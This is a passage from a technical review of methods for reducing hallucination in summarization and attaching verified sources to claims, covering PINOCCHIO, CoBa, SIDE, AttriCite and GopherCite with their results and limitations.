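On the full XSUM test set, PINOCCHIO produced summaries for 8,345 of 11,333 articles and abstained on the other 26%. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, whose human-written summaries stay close to the source's wording, it abstained on only 47 of 10,990. It rarely backtracked on these articles, and its ROUGE scores were the same as BART's.

The highest abstention rate was on a second set of scientific concepts, which uses the openings of Wikipedia articles as its target summaries. PINOCCHIO wrote 2,335 outputs for 5,839 inputs, so it abstained on 60%. The first version of the paper lists 4,647 BART outputs for this set, which would make the rate 50%. On the concepts that people rated, the rate was 23%. King and colleagues note that the papers cited on Wikipedia often contain less information about a concept than the papers used for the rated set, which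 may explain much of the difference. Nobody rated the outputs for the Wikipedia-based set, so the F1 of 0.345 does not measure performance on a task where the system abstains most of the time.

Abstaining is useful only if the summary would have been bad. On XSUM, BART's summaries of the skipped articles averaged about 3.5, between "key details made up" (3) and "minor details not fully supported" (4). The filter picks out worse cases, but it also skips some articles whose summaries a reader could have used.

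Outputs that passed the checks still contained errors that word matching can't detect. King and colleagues examined 20 flawed concept descriptions and found three common causes, each in about a fifth of them. PINOCCHIO had changed the meaning when paraphrasing, treated two different things as the same, or mishandled mathematical notation. In one paraphrase, a method with a long history of use became the method of choice.

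### Comparison with a fact corrector and two automatic measures

King and colleagues also looked at an existing system that used facts extracted from the source to correct summaries after a model called UniLM had written them. It changed about 5% of the XSUM test summaries. In a sample of 100 changes, improvements exceeded new errors by 15 percentage points, which implies a net improvement on less than 1% of all the summaries. King and colleagues put PINOCCHIO's net improvement at about 8.5%. However, the two systems started from different summarizers, and the corrector never withheld a summary.

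King and colleagues then tested whether automatic measures could replace their annotators. When an annotator preferred one of two XSUM summaries, FactCC scored the same one higher 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. FEQA, which generates questions from a summary and tries to answer them from the source, agreed with the annotator 58.5% of the time. These results are evidence against using either measure to score XSUM summaries. They did not test PINOCCHIO's checks as a measure, so the results don't show that the checks recognize unsupported claims better than FactCC does.

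### Is it more explainable?

King and colleagues describe their method as "more explainable compared to black-box models". They are comparing it with the data filter of Matsumaru and colleagues, which they credit to the wrong authors. They did not test the claim, for example by asking people to predict or diagnose the system's decisions. The claim has some merit, because a developer can record which check let a token through, or see that a rejected token failed them all. A support checker's score of 0.3 does not provide a comparable explanation.

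Those reasons are limited, however, because some of the checks rely on trained models. One of the eight uses predictions from RoBERTa, which has millions of learned parameters. If "midfielder" passes because RoBERTa predicted it, the developer learns that the word is common in such sentences, but not why RoBERTa ranked it so highly or whether the source supports it. The similarity check relies on learned representations of words, and the matching checks rely on BART's attention, which may not show why BART chose a word.

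King and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting about 20 samples from each dataset. A developer can see that a token failed because its similarity was 0.14, but there is no principled reason for the limit to be 0.15. In preliminary experiments, the settings that worked for BART did not work unchanged for PEGASUS, another summarizer. Readers of the finished summary don't see the similarity scores or thresholds, and they get no link to the source.

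### Two rules instead of eight

In *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) describe CoBa, a simpler system of the same kind that they developed before they knew of PINOCCHIO. CoBa rejects a token if the model gives it a probability below a threshold. A stricter version also rejects tokens whose learned representations are too far from those of every word in the source. After rejecting a token, CoBa tries another, and it backtracks if none passes.

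The researchers first checked whether low probability is a useful warning of hallucination. They took summaries in which Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked hallucinations, and measured the probability that a language model, Flan-T5, gave each token. The average was about 0.2 at the first token of a hallucination and 0.5 to 0.6 elsewhere. The values varied widely, so a threshold will reject some good tokens and miss some hallucinations.

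CoBa raised the AlignScore of Flan-T5's summaries of XSUM articles from 0.723 to 0.791. AlignScore is a learned measure of how well an article supports its summary. LLaMA's summaries were better to begin with and improved less, from 0.798 to 0.805. The thresholds for probability and distance were 0.2 and 0.5 with Flan-T5, and 0.3 and 0.9 with LLaMA. CoBa's two rules are easier to follow than PINOCCHIO's eight, but their thresholds still need tuning for each model.

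Unlike PINOCCHIO, CoBa switches off its rules and uses greedy decoding if the search takes too many steps, which happened in under 3% of cases at moderate thresholds. The reader always gets a summary, but in those cases it is written without any checks.

### A learned checker inside beam search

In *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, Sridhar and Visser (2022) objected that setting PINOCCHIO's thresholds takes detailed knowledge of the dataset, task and model, which is impractical when the texts change over time. They replaced the rules with a trained support checker.

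Such checkers expect complete sentences, and a beam contains unfinished ones. For each likely next token, Sridhar and Visser therefore had the summarizer complete the text greedily, a technique known as look-ahead, and gave the completed summary to the checker. They then combined the checker's probability that the source supports it with the summarizer's probability for the token:

$$P_{\text{weighted}} = (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{model}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{support}}$$

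The search uses this weighted value to decide which texts to keep. (The paper's algorithm listing swaps the two weights, but its results fit the equation.) In one example, the tennis player Venus Williams had been in a car accident that led to a man's death. All five texts in the beam said that Williams had died when α was 0, which ignores the checker, but none did when α was 0.2 or 0.8.

Four people rated how well 50 articles supported their summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sridhar and Visser's new method averaged 3.48, ordinary beam search 3.37 and PINOCCHIO 3.21. The difference from PINOCCHIO was statistically significant, but Sridhar and Visser report no significant difference from ordinary beam search. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, their method scored below ordinary beam search on all four automatic measures they used.

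PINOCCHIO's low score may be misleading. Sridhar and Visser gave a low score when a system produced no summary, at least on the automatic measures. They also ran the smaller version of BART, for which PINOCCHIO's thresholds may have been wrong. One of their examples shows why the scoring of missing summaries matters. The article reports that Atlético Madrid lost to a late goal from a player named Charles. Ordinary beam search credited the only goal to Cristiano Ronaldo, whom the article never mentions. Sridhar and Visser's new method produced a summary in which Atlético lost "to Charles at the Nou Camp", which was also an invention. PINOCCHIO produced nothing, which was arguably the best of the three results.

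Look-ahead is also slow. Liu and colleagues tried a similar method from *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) and needed 108 hours to produce 5,000 summaries. A faster option is to generate several complete summaries and have a checker choose one, as *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) does. That can't help if every candidate contains a false claim. The checker may also choose badly. In earlier work cited in the 2023 paper, re-ranking with an NLI model put 3% more unfaithful summaries in first place.

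Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, point out another problem with look-ahead. If the completed summary is unsupported, the error may lie in the guessed ending, and the search then penalizes a beginning that was fine. They trained a checker on unfinished text instead. It counts a beginning as supported if some sensible ending would make the whole text supported. When the checker's probability *p* for a token is below 0.5, the program adjusts the token's score ℓ, the number from which the model calculates its probability:

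$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \lambda \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1 and *p* = 0.1, the token becomes nine times less likely relative to tokens without a penalty. Unlike a failed check in PINOCCHIO, the penalty doesn't rule the token out.

Harary and colleagues tested the method on XSUM with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. According to a separate checker, 66.7% of sentences were supported with ordinary decoding, 70.9% with look-ahead and 74.8% with the new method. A summary took 1.7 seconds with ordinary decoding, 114 with look-ahead and 4.8 with the new method. The method also helped a better summarizer, an eight-billion-parameter model, raising its share of supported sentences from 81.5% to 87.0%.

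The new checker makes many mistakes. On unfinished sentences from real model output, it detected unsupported text with an F1 of 47.6, compared with 33.3 for the best existing checker of similar size. It did worst near the start of a sentence, where catching an error would be most useful. Harary and colleagues warn that it can miss unsupported text, and that people may then trust the summary more than they should.

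## SIDE: learning from Wikipedia editors which source fits a claim

Summaries from PINOCCHIO and the later decoding methods come without links to the text that supports them. Training a model to supply such links requires examples of claims paired with good sources. Wikipedia has millions of these pairs, because its verifiability policy calls for editors to cite a source for any claim that readers are likely to challenge. Training on them is a form of citation supervision, in which the label or reward depends on which source goes with a claim.

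### Earlier work on Wikipedia's citations

*Finding News Citations for Wikipedia* (Fetahu, Markert and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that suggests news articles for statements on Wikipedia. One classifier predicts whether a statement needs a news article or another kind of source, such as a book. A search engine then retrieves 100 articles, and a second classifier accepts or rejects each one. Its features measure how well the article's wording matches the statement, how central the statement is to the article, and how often editors cite the same publisher on similar subjects. The second classifier therefore learns from editors' choices about a publisher's reputation as well as whether an article supports a statement.

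The researchers tested the system on 20 million articles, of which editors had cited fewer than 1%. Of the articles the system suggested, 67% were ones that editors had cited for the same statement, compared with 25% of the search engine's top results.

A related task is to predict which sentences need a citation. In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a neural network on 20,000 sentences from featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors have chosen as their best. Half of the sentences had citations, and the network predicted which ones with an average F1 of 0.904. Individual editors, shown featured articles with the citations removed, scored 0.766, mainly because they asked for citations on many sentences that originally had none. Redi and colleagues suggest that the network did better because it learned from the combined decisions of many editors. The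 comparison also favours the network because the published article defines the right answer, so an editor who wants a citation where the article has none counts as wrong, even if the request is reasonable.

The Wikimedia Foundation now runs a newer system of this kind. Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues (2026) tested it in ten languages in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*. The system examines only uncited sentences and accepts every existing citation as correct. The data behind it show how much these labels depend on local custom. In German, the median featured article has citations on 23% of its sentences, compared with 40% to 57% in the other nine languages. German editors often list their sources at the end of an article instead of attaching them to sentences.

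### How SIDE finds a replacement

Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, describe SIDE, a system developed mainly at Meta that does question existing citations. It looks for citations that probably don't support their claims and suggests better ones. It takes each claim as an editor wrote it, whereas models such as GopherCite write the claim as well as the citation. SIDE works in five steps:

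1. **Encode the claim.** SIDE takes the text before the citation mark, along with the titles of the section and the article. The extra context helps because a sentence may refer to its subject only as "she" or "the party". In a sample of 30 sentences, about a third could not be understood without working out such a reference.
2. **Search the web.** Two programs search a snapshot of 134 million web pages, cut into 906 million passages. For the sparse search, a language model writes a query, and the program looks for passages that share its words. For the dense search, neural networks turn the claim and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the program returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's. This can find a passage that makes the same point in different words. Each search contributes 100 results.
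3. **Score each passage.** A fine-tuned version of BERT reads the claim and a passage together, and gives a score for how well the passage supports the claim.
4. **Rank the documents.** Each document receives the score of its best passage.
5. **Suggest a source.** If a retrieved document outranks the existing citation, SIDE offers it as a replacement.

If *f*(*c*, *p*) is BERT's score for claim *c* and passage *p*, the score of a document *d* is

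$$S(c, d) = \max_{p \in d} f(c, p)$$

Like FactCCX, which marks a single span, SIDE may therefore undervalue a page whose evidence is spread over several passages.

The score also only ranks documents, so the best one may still be a bad source. In one example from the paper, Wikipedia said that the leader of Britain First, a British far-right party, had handed over to the deputy because of a prison sentence. The best passage in the existing source reported the handover but not the prison sentence, and it scored 2.6. SIDE suggested a newspaper report of the deputy's conviction in an unrelated case. Its best passage scored 9.97 but didn't mention the handover. An editor who looked only at the ranking would have replaced a partly relevant source with a worse one. Petroni and colleagues present this as a case in which both scores are fairly low, which suggests that SIDE found no good evidence.

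### What the editors' citations teach

To train SIDE, Petroni and colleagues collected WAFER, a dataset of about 3.8 million citations from English Wikipedia with the text of the cited web pages. All the trained parts of SIDE learn from these citations. The query writer learns to produce the title of the page that the editor cited, and the dense search learns to place the claim's vector near that page's passages. The BERT scorer learns to rank the editor's source above the other documents that the searches return:

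$$S(c, d_{\text{editor}}) > S(c, d_{\text{retrieved}})$$

The label identifies a page but not which passage on it contains the evidence. Training therefore alternates between estimating the passage and adjusting the model to fit that estimate.

These labels can be wrong in two ways. First, the editor's source may not support the claim, which is the problem SIDE is meant to fix. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare claims in biographies of 1,485 people with the cited pages that a program could download. The model classified 26.5% of the cited claims in the main text as unsupported by those pages. Some of these claims may also cite a book or a paywalled article that the program couldn't read.

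Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WiCE*, had people label a sample of the same Wikipedia claims that SIDE uses. In the portion for which they report percentages, the cited pages fully supported 33.0% of the sentences, partly supported 54.7% and did not support 12.3%. These figures make the citations look worse than they are, because the researchers had already removed sentences that an automatic checker found fully supported. A typical sentence in the sample makes three separate claims, and a citation that partly supports it may cover only one or two of them.

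The second kind of error affects the documents that SIDE learns to rank lower. Suppose an editor cites the council's website for the closure of Alder Bridge, and the search also finds a local newspaper article that reports it. Training treats the newspaper article as a worse source even if it supports the claim equally well. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy, but found them useful on average.

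### Recovering the original source

The first test was whether SIDE could find the source that an editor had used. The test set has 4,568 citations.

| Method | Original source ranked first | Original source among 200 results |
|---|---|---|
| Dense search | 17.1% | 77.3% |
| Sparse search | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Both searches, then the BERT scorer | 48.3% | 85.1% |

The scorer nearly doubled the success rate of the better search. The searches missed the original source for about 15% of claims. When the source was among the results, the scorer ranked it first about 57% of the time.

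The test was easier than a search of the live web, because Petroni and colleagues included only citations whose source was in their snapshot, about 250,000 of the millions they collected. But the measure is also strict, because it counts SIDE as wrong when it ranks another page first, even though that page may also support the claim. The 48.3% is therefore the rate of agreement with editors, not the share of good suggestions.

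### Detecting failed citations, and a rule about web addresses

Wikipedia's editors can mark a citation as having failed verification, which means that the source does not support the claim. Petroni and colleagues mixed 730 of these citations with 738 from featured articles and ranked them all by SIDE's score. When they set the threshold low enough to catch only 15% of the failed citations, about 90% of the flagged citations had failed. That is about 110 correct flags and 12 false alarms, with about 620 failed citations missed. SIDE's training data included no examples of failed citations.

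About half of the citations in this test had failed. In a collection where only one in ten had failed, the same error rates would mean that about half of the flags were right, rather than nine out of ten. An editor could still use the ranking to decide which citations to check first, as Petroni and colleagues intend.

The researchers also tried a rule that counts the parts of a web address after the site's name, without any training or reading of the page. A newspaper's home page address has none, while an article's may have four or five. Failed citations often link to a general page, so a short address is a warning sign. Petroni and colleagues call this rule "a remarkably solid baseline", although SIDE's scorer did better overall.

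The rule may have been helped by the choice of good test citations, which all came from featured articles, where links tend to go to very specific pages. It would also miss an irrelevant article with a long address, and it can't suggest a replacement. Still, its success shows that some failed citations are easy to spot, so a high score on this test doesn't necessarily require a model that can compare a claim with its evidence. The rule's result is also easier to explain than a neural network's score, since an editor can see that a link leads only to a home page.

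### Which source people prefer

Petroni and colleagues ran two studies in which people compared SIDE's suggestion with the existing citation without knowing which was which. The first used paid crowd workers and covered 2,016 claims for which SIDE had scored its own suggestion higher than the existing citation. The second used a public demonstration that included only existing citations SIDE scored below zero. By the time of the preprint, 43 Wikipedia users had made 106 judgements there.

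The preprint gives different results for these studies. Its abstract reports that crowd workers preferred SIDE's source 70% of the time for the 10% of citations most likely to fail. Its introduction gives over 60% for all the claims and over 80% for those with very low scores, which may be a narrower group than the worst 10%. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in October 2023. Science in the News' *AI validates quality of sources on Wikipedia*, a short summary of that version, gives the crowd figures as over 60% and over 80%. The final figures for the Wikipedia users come from Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants*.

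| Judges | Version | Chose SIDE's source | Chose the existing source | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, all claims tested | Preprint and journal | Over 60% | Not given | Not given |
| Crowd workers, worst 10% of citations | Preprint abstract | 70% | Not given | Not given |
| Crowd workers, very low scores | Preprint introduction and journal | Over 80% | Not given | Not given |
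| Wikipedia users | Preprint | 26% | 16% | 39% |
| Wikipedia users | Journal | 21% | 10% | 39% |

The preprint's abstract also states that, among Wikipedia users, SIDE's suggestion "collects over 60% more preferences" than the existing citation. The 60% is a relative difference (26% is about 1.6 times 16%), not the share of users who preferred SIDE. The researchers planned to continue the demonstration after the preprint, which probably explains the lower percentages in the journal.

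Scientific American describes the 39% as having no preference, but it also quotes Aleksandra Urman, a computational communication scientist at the University of Zurich, as saying that users were twice as likely to want neither source as to want SIDE's. The preprint also calls that option "neither". In the final figures, then, users chose SIDE's source about twice as often as the existing citation, but most often rejected both. As Urman points out, an editor would still have to search for a source in those cases.

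The crowd workers' judgements are less reliable than the large number of claims suggests. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance), was 0.2 on which source was better and only 0.11 on how much evidence the existing citation gave. Petroni and colleagues took the majority vote of five workers for each claim, which averages out some careless mistakes but doesn't make a difficult question easier to judge.

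The workers also saw only one passage from each source, chosen by SIDE's own scorer. The researchers later checked 136 existing citations in which workers had found no evidence, and found full evidence in 30% of them, either in one passage or spread over several. In another 7%, the evidence was in something the program hadn't captured, such as a video. Only 41% had no evidence. Missing such evidence counts against the existing citation, so the crowd study probably exaggerates SIDE's advantage. The Wikipedia users could read each source in full, which may be one reason they chose SIDE's suggestion less often.

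### AttriCite: a reward for finding the author's citation

The citations in academic papers can serve as training labels, as those in Wikipedia articles do. *AttriCite* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid a citation in a passage from a computer science paper and trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, to find the cited work. Unlike SIDE, which searches and ranks in a fixed order, the AttriCite model decides what to search for, whether to read a result and when to stop.

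The tools come from *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system developed without training a model. AttriCite can search the academic index Semantic Scholar, read a paper or look for a phrase in it, and select a paper as its answer. It has five actions per passage, including the final selection and any invalid actions. The program hides the paper the passage came from, so the model can't look up the answer in that paper's bibliography. The model can select only papers it has found in the index, so it can't invent a reference.

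For each training passage, the model makes eight attempts, and each one earns a reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the selected paper is the one the author cited} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so training makes the actions in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

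Choi and colleagues trained the model on 350 passages from 2024 papers and tested it on 299 passages from 2025 papers. None of the works cited in the test passages appeared in the 2024 data.

| System | Chose the author's citation | Found it in a search | Chose it once found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result of one fixed query | 35.5% | 35.5% | Not applicable |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 49.4% | 58.6% | 84.2% |
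| gpt-oss-20b | 49.7% | Not given | Not given |
| AttriCite | 59.8% | 68.1% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.7% | 70.9% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | Not given | Not given |

Training raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 14.5. Most of the gain came from better searches. For example, one passage contained the claim that a model's decision to refuse a harmful request is "mediated by a single direction", a phrase that is also in the cited paper's title. The untrained model ended up searching for research on human decision making and never found the paper. AttriCite kept the distinctive words in its query and found it immediately.

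The success rate also rose on 143 passages from biomedical papers, from 42.9% to 54.1%. Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model with no special training for the task, still did much better than AttriCite. Choi and colleagues did not compare their method with supervised fine-tuning on successful searches, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary.

They also tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the cited paper appeared in a search, even if the model didn't select it. With 350 training passages, this lowered the success rate to 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the success rate was nearly the same with the bonus (58.3%) as without it (59.0%). The larger training set did not improve on the original 59.8%, although other training settings also changed.

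As with SIDE, the researchers removed some of the hardest cases before testing. They kept a passage only if a simple search using the passage's words ranked the cited paper in the top 20. Passages that describe a work in quite different words are therefore missing from both training and testing.

### When another source would do

SIDE and AttriCite both treat one citation chosen by a person as the right answer. Training and testing therefore take little effort, because a program can check whether two documents are the same without judging their content. But this method counts a good alternative source as an error.

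Fetahu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They showed crowd workers 11,803 suggestions that didn't match the editor's citation, each next to the article the editor had cited. The workers found both articles suitable in 38.2% of cases and only the suggestion suitable in 19.4%, so more than half of the apparent errors were acceptable. Counting these as correct raised the system's precision from 67% to 86%.

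The problem also affects academic citations. On CiteME, the set of 130 passages used to test CiteGuard, people found the original citation only 69.2% of the time. Choi and colleagues asked experts whether CiteGuard's other suggestions offered evidence at least as good as the original. With GPT-4o running the system, 62.9% of first suggestions were acceptable, while 45.1% matched the original citation.

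Accepting alternatives also eliminated DeepSeek-R1's lead over Kimi-K2. By exact match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.1% and Kimi-K2 59.7%, but both scored 71.6% by the experts' judgements. Exact-match scores can therefore make both models look worse than they are and mislead a developer choosing between them.

Rewarding only the source the author cited teaches the model to avoid some good answers. In one AttriCite test passage, the author wrote that FlashAttention, a method for speeding up language models, saves memory, and cited the paper on its second version. AttriCite chose the paper on the first version. In training, that choice would earn no reward, just like choosing a paper about an unrelated subject. Choi and colleagues audited 100 passages and found a plausible alternative source for 15. The effect on training is hard to estimate because nobody has trained a version of AttriCite that also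 rewards acceptable alternatives.

The opposite error is to reward a citation that doesn't support the claim. In the same audit, the author's citation directly supported the passage in 68 cases and partly supported it in five. In 20 it gave background, in six it was merely related to the subject, and in one the relationship was unclear. Authors have good reasons to cite background, but a reader who wants evidence for a claim needs a source that supports it. Choi and colleagues treat checking for support as a separate, later step. Their stated aim is "faithful attribution", by which they mean identifying the source that the author intended. "Faithful" can also mean that a model relied on the cited text, but that sense doesn't apply here, because a person wrote the passage before AttriCite began its search.

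Existing citations also provide no examples of claims that have no good source. Petroni and colleagues assume that every claim on Wikipedia is verifiable and note that Wikipedia has no labels from which a model could learn otherwise. In AttriCite's training, selecting the wrong paper and selecting none both earn zero, so guessing can only increase the reward. Kalai and colleagues blame this same incentive for factual errors in language models. A summarizer trained with such a reward would learn to attach a source to every sentence, even if the source contained no evidence for it, as with the notice and the sentence that dates Alder Bridge to 1931.

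## GopherCite: training a model to quote its evidence

SIDE and AttriCite find sources for claims that people have already written, and they learn from the source each person chose. GopherCite writes the claim itself, then copies out a passage as evidence. People judge the two together, so any quotation that supports the claim can earn a reward. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which DeepMind built from its 280-billion-parameter language model, Gopher. GopherCite answers questions instead of summarizing, using pages from Google Search or a single document that the user supplies.

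### The claim comes before the quotation

GopherCite writes its claim, the title of the source and the quotation as one string, with marks between the parts. This is its answer to a question about the cartoon series *Scooby-Doo*, with the quotation shortened:

`%<A Great Dane dog.>%(Scooby-Doo)%[... and their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo.]%`

The model writes from left to right, so the probability of the string has two factors. With *q* for the question and *c* for the documents,

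$$P(\text{claim}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim}, q, c)$$

This order is convenient for developers, who can calculate how probable a claim is without considering its evidence, or supply their own claim and have the model continue with a quotation. But the model commits to a claim before choosing any evidence. Once it has written that Alder Bridge dates from 1931, it can only quote whatever comes closest to supporting that date. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that even a good quotation may not show why the model made the claim.

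### The training loop

The researchers found no existing dataset of answers with good quotations, so they had Gopher write one and people select from it. The process has five steps:

1. Put a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt and have it write tens of thousands of candidate answers with evidence.
2. Show people two candidates for the same question. They mark whether each is *plausible* (a reasonable reply) and *supported* (the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true), and say which they prefer.
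3. Fine-tune Gopher on answers that people marked as both plausible and supported.
4. Train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer.
5. Use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning.

The newly trained models then supplied candidates for the next round. The researchers ran the loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that need longer explanations.

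Fine-tuning lasted 60 steps and used 5,151 examples. Afterwards, the model quoted its source exactly about 75% of the time on new questions, without any rule to enforce this. The researchers stopped early so that the model would keep Gopher's general abilities and still give varied answers.

The reward model is a smaller version of Gopher, with seven billion parameters. It gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*), and training fits the scores to people's choices:

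$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A one-point lead in score therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model also learns to predict whether people will mark an answer as both plausible and supported.

A program, rather than human raters, produced 5,817 of GopherCite's 33,242 training comparisons by adapting FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. In some of these comparisons, both answers make the same claim, but one has a genuine quotation as evidence and the other has random sentences. The reward model can tell the two apart only by the evidence, so these comparisons are a particularly direct way to teach it to judge citations.

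During reinforcement learning, the reward is the reward model's score, and a penalty keeps GopherCite from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. A program also deducts a fixed amount if the title is wrong, the quotation doesn't match the source, or part of the string is missing. The reward for citing well is mostly learned from people, with a few hand-written rules for mistakes that a program can detect.

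### Choosing the best of many answers

GopherCite can also use the reward model to choose among its answers, without further training. It can write many answers to a question, each from one of the search results, and show the user the one with the highest score. Menick and colleagues tested this reranking on the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learned versions, using 115 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and 121 from ELI5, which comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the share of answers that people judged both plausible and supported.

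| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement-learned, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement-learned, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answer and evidence from the dataset's human annotators | 83.5% | Not available |

With one answer per question, reinforcement learning added about ten percentage points on both sets. Reranking the fine-tuned model's answers added more, nearly 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5. Combining the two methods helped on ELI5 but not on Natural Questions, where reranking produced 92 good answers with the fine-tuned model and 86 with the reinforcement-learned model. That difference could be chance, but the researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves reranking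 less to choose from, and that it used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

The headline figures of 80% and 67% apply to filtered questions. The researchers kept an ELI5 question only if its top Reddit answer included a link, which favours questions answerable from a source. Some of the Natural Questions were also easy to support. When the researchers paired the annotators' correct answer with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article, people accepted 19.1% of the pairs. Choosing the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer raised this to 51.3%, without any training.

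### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also abstain, replying "I don't know" when the reward model scores its best answer below a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold, but the scoring is learned from human judgements. PINOCCHIO instead abstains based on limits on backtracking and entropy. When GopherCite declined 30% of the questions, over 90% of its remaining answers on Natural Questions were good, and over 80% on ELI5. The reward model's scores identified bad answers better than the probability GopherCite gave to each answer.

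These percentages don't show how many good answers GopherCite withholds when it abstains. If it answers all of 100 questions from Natural Questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answers only 70 and gets 90% right, it gives 63 good answers and seven bad ones, so it withholds about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better on ELI5, where it withholds about 11 good answers and 19 bad ones. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a bad answer does than a missing one.

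### Supported answers that are false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When people judged the answers with the quotations in view, they rated 59.3% plausible and supported. When they compared the answers alone with a list of correct and incorrect ones, they rated only 22.4% true.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as supported. The first arguably fails the according-to test of Rashkin and colleagues, because a page that reports a slogan does not assert that the drink gives anyone wings. The raters' comments show that they knew such answers weren't literally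 true, but their instructions did not cover slogans or fiction.

The requirement to quote also makes some true answers hard to give. Few people write that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a search may find nothing to quote for the correct answer. GopherCite did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because it found an article that debunks the usual myth. Overall, training to quote made almost no difference on this test. GopherCite's answers were both true and informative 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Gopher answering from memory.

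It may be acceptable for a summarizer of a single document to repeat an error in it, such as the misprinted £2 million in the bridge notice, but the quotation will still mislead readers who take it as proof of the sum.

### What the rule guarantees

GopherCite uses a hand-written rule, called constrained sampling, to control how it quotes. A program tracks whether the model is writing the claim, the document title or the quotation, and gives a probability of zero to any token not allowed in that part. It allows any token in the claim. In the title, it allows only tokens that match the title of a document in the input. In the quotation, it allows only tokens that continue a stretch of text from the documents, start a new stretch or end the quotation.

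If GopherCite has begun to quote "Alder Bridge closed to lorries on 3" from the bridge notice, the next word can only be "March", however high a probability the model assigns to "April". Like PINOCCHIO, the program rejects tokens as the model writes them, but it has no similarity scores or thresholds to tune, and it doesn't constrain the claim.

The rule does not require the quotation to be relevant. GopherCite could write that the bridge dates from 1931 and quote "The council has £2 million for repairs." The rule also allows misleading extracts. If the notice said "The council denies that the bridge is unsafe for cars", GopherCite could quote "the bridge is unsafe for cars". The raters and the reward model probably wouldn't detect this, because they receive the quotation without the text around it.

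The model has to learn through training to choose relevant quotations, and it sometimes fails. Asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines from the poem that contain no date. In the ELI5 test, before any fine-tuning, Gopher with only a prompt and the quotation rule gave plausible and supported answers to just 20.7% of the questions.

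Newer models can often quote exactly without the rule. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, ignoring small differences such as capitalization, and another language model judged whether they supported the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

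Most of the shortfall came from quotations that covered only part of a claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation included only the aspirin recommendation, not the timing. When the judge searched the sections the model had received, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the model had mostly reported the guidelines correctly but quoted too little of them.

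Smaller models still have trouble copying text exactly. In the same study, only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed the check. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, tested open models with four to eight billion parameters on contracts, scientific papers and computer code. The models replaced words partway through a passage or continued past its end. A small add-on that controls when copying starts and stops raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms, without changing the models.

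Enforcing exact quotation can also leave the reader with no answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule much like GopherCite's on two open models. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, about 40% of attempts with an enforced format failed even after retries, and the system then gave no answer. The rule still raised one model's overlap with the correct evidence from 12.8 to 55.1 on a scale of 100, but a looser method reached 61.9 by letting the model write freely and then replacing any near-copy with the closest passage in the source. On biomedical questions, the rule lowered the other model's score from 28.8 to 20.8.

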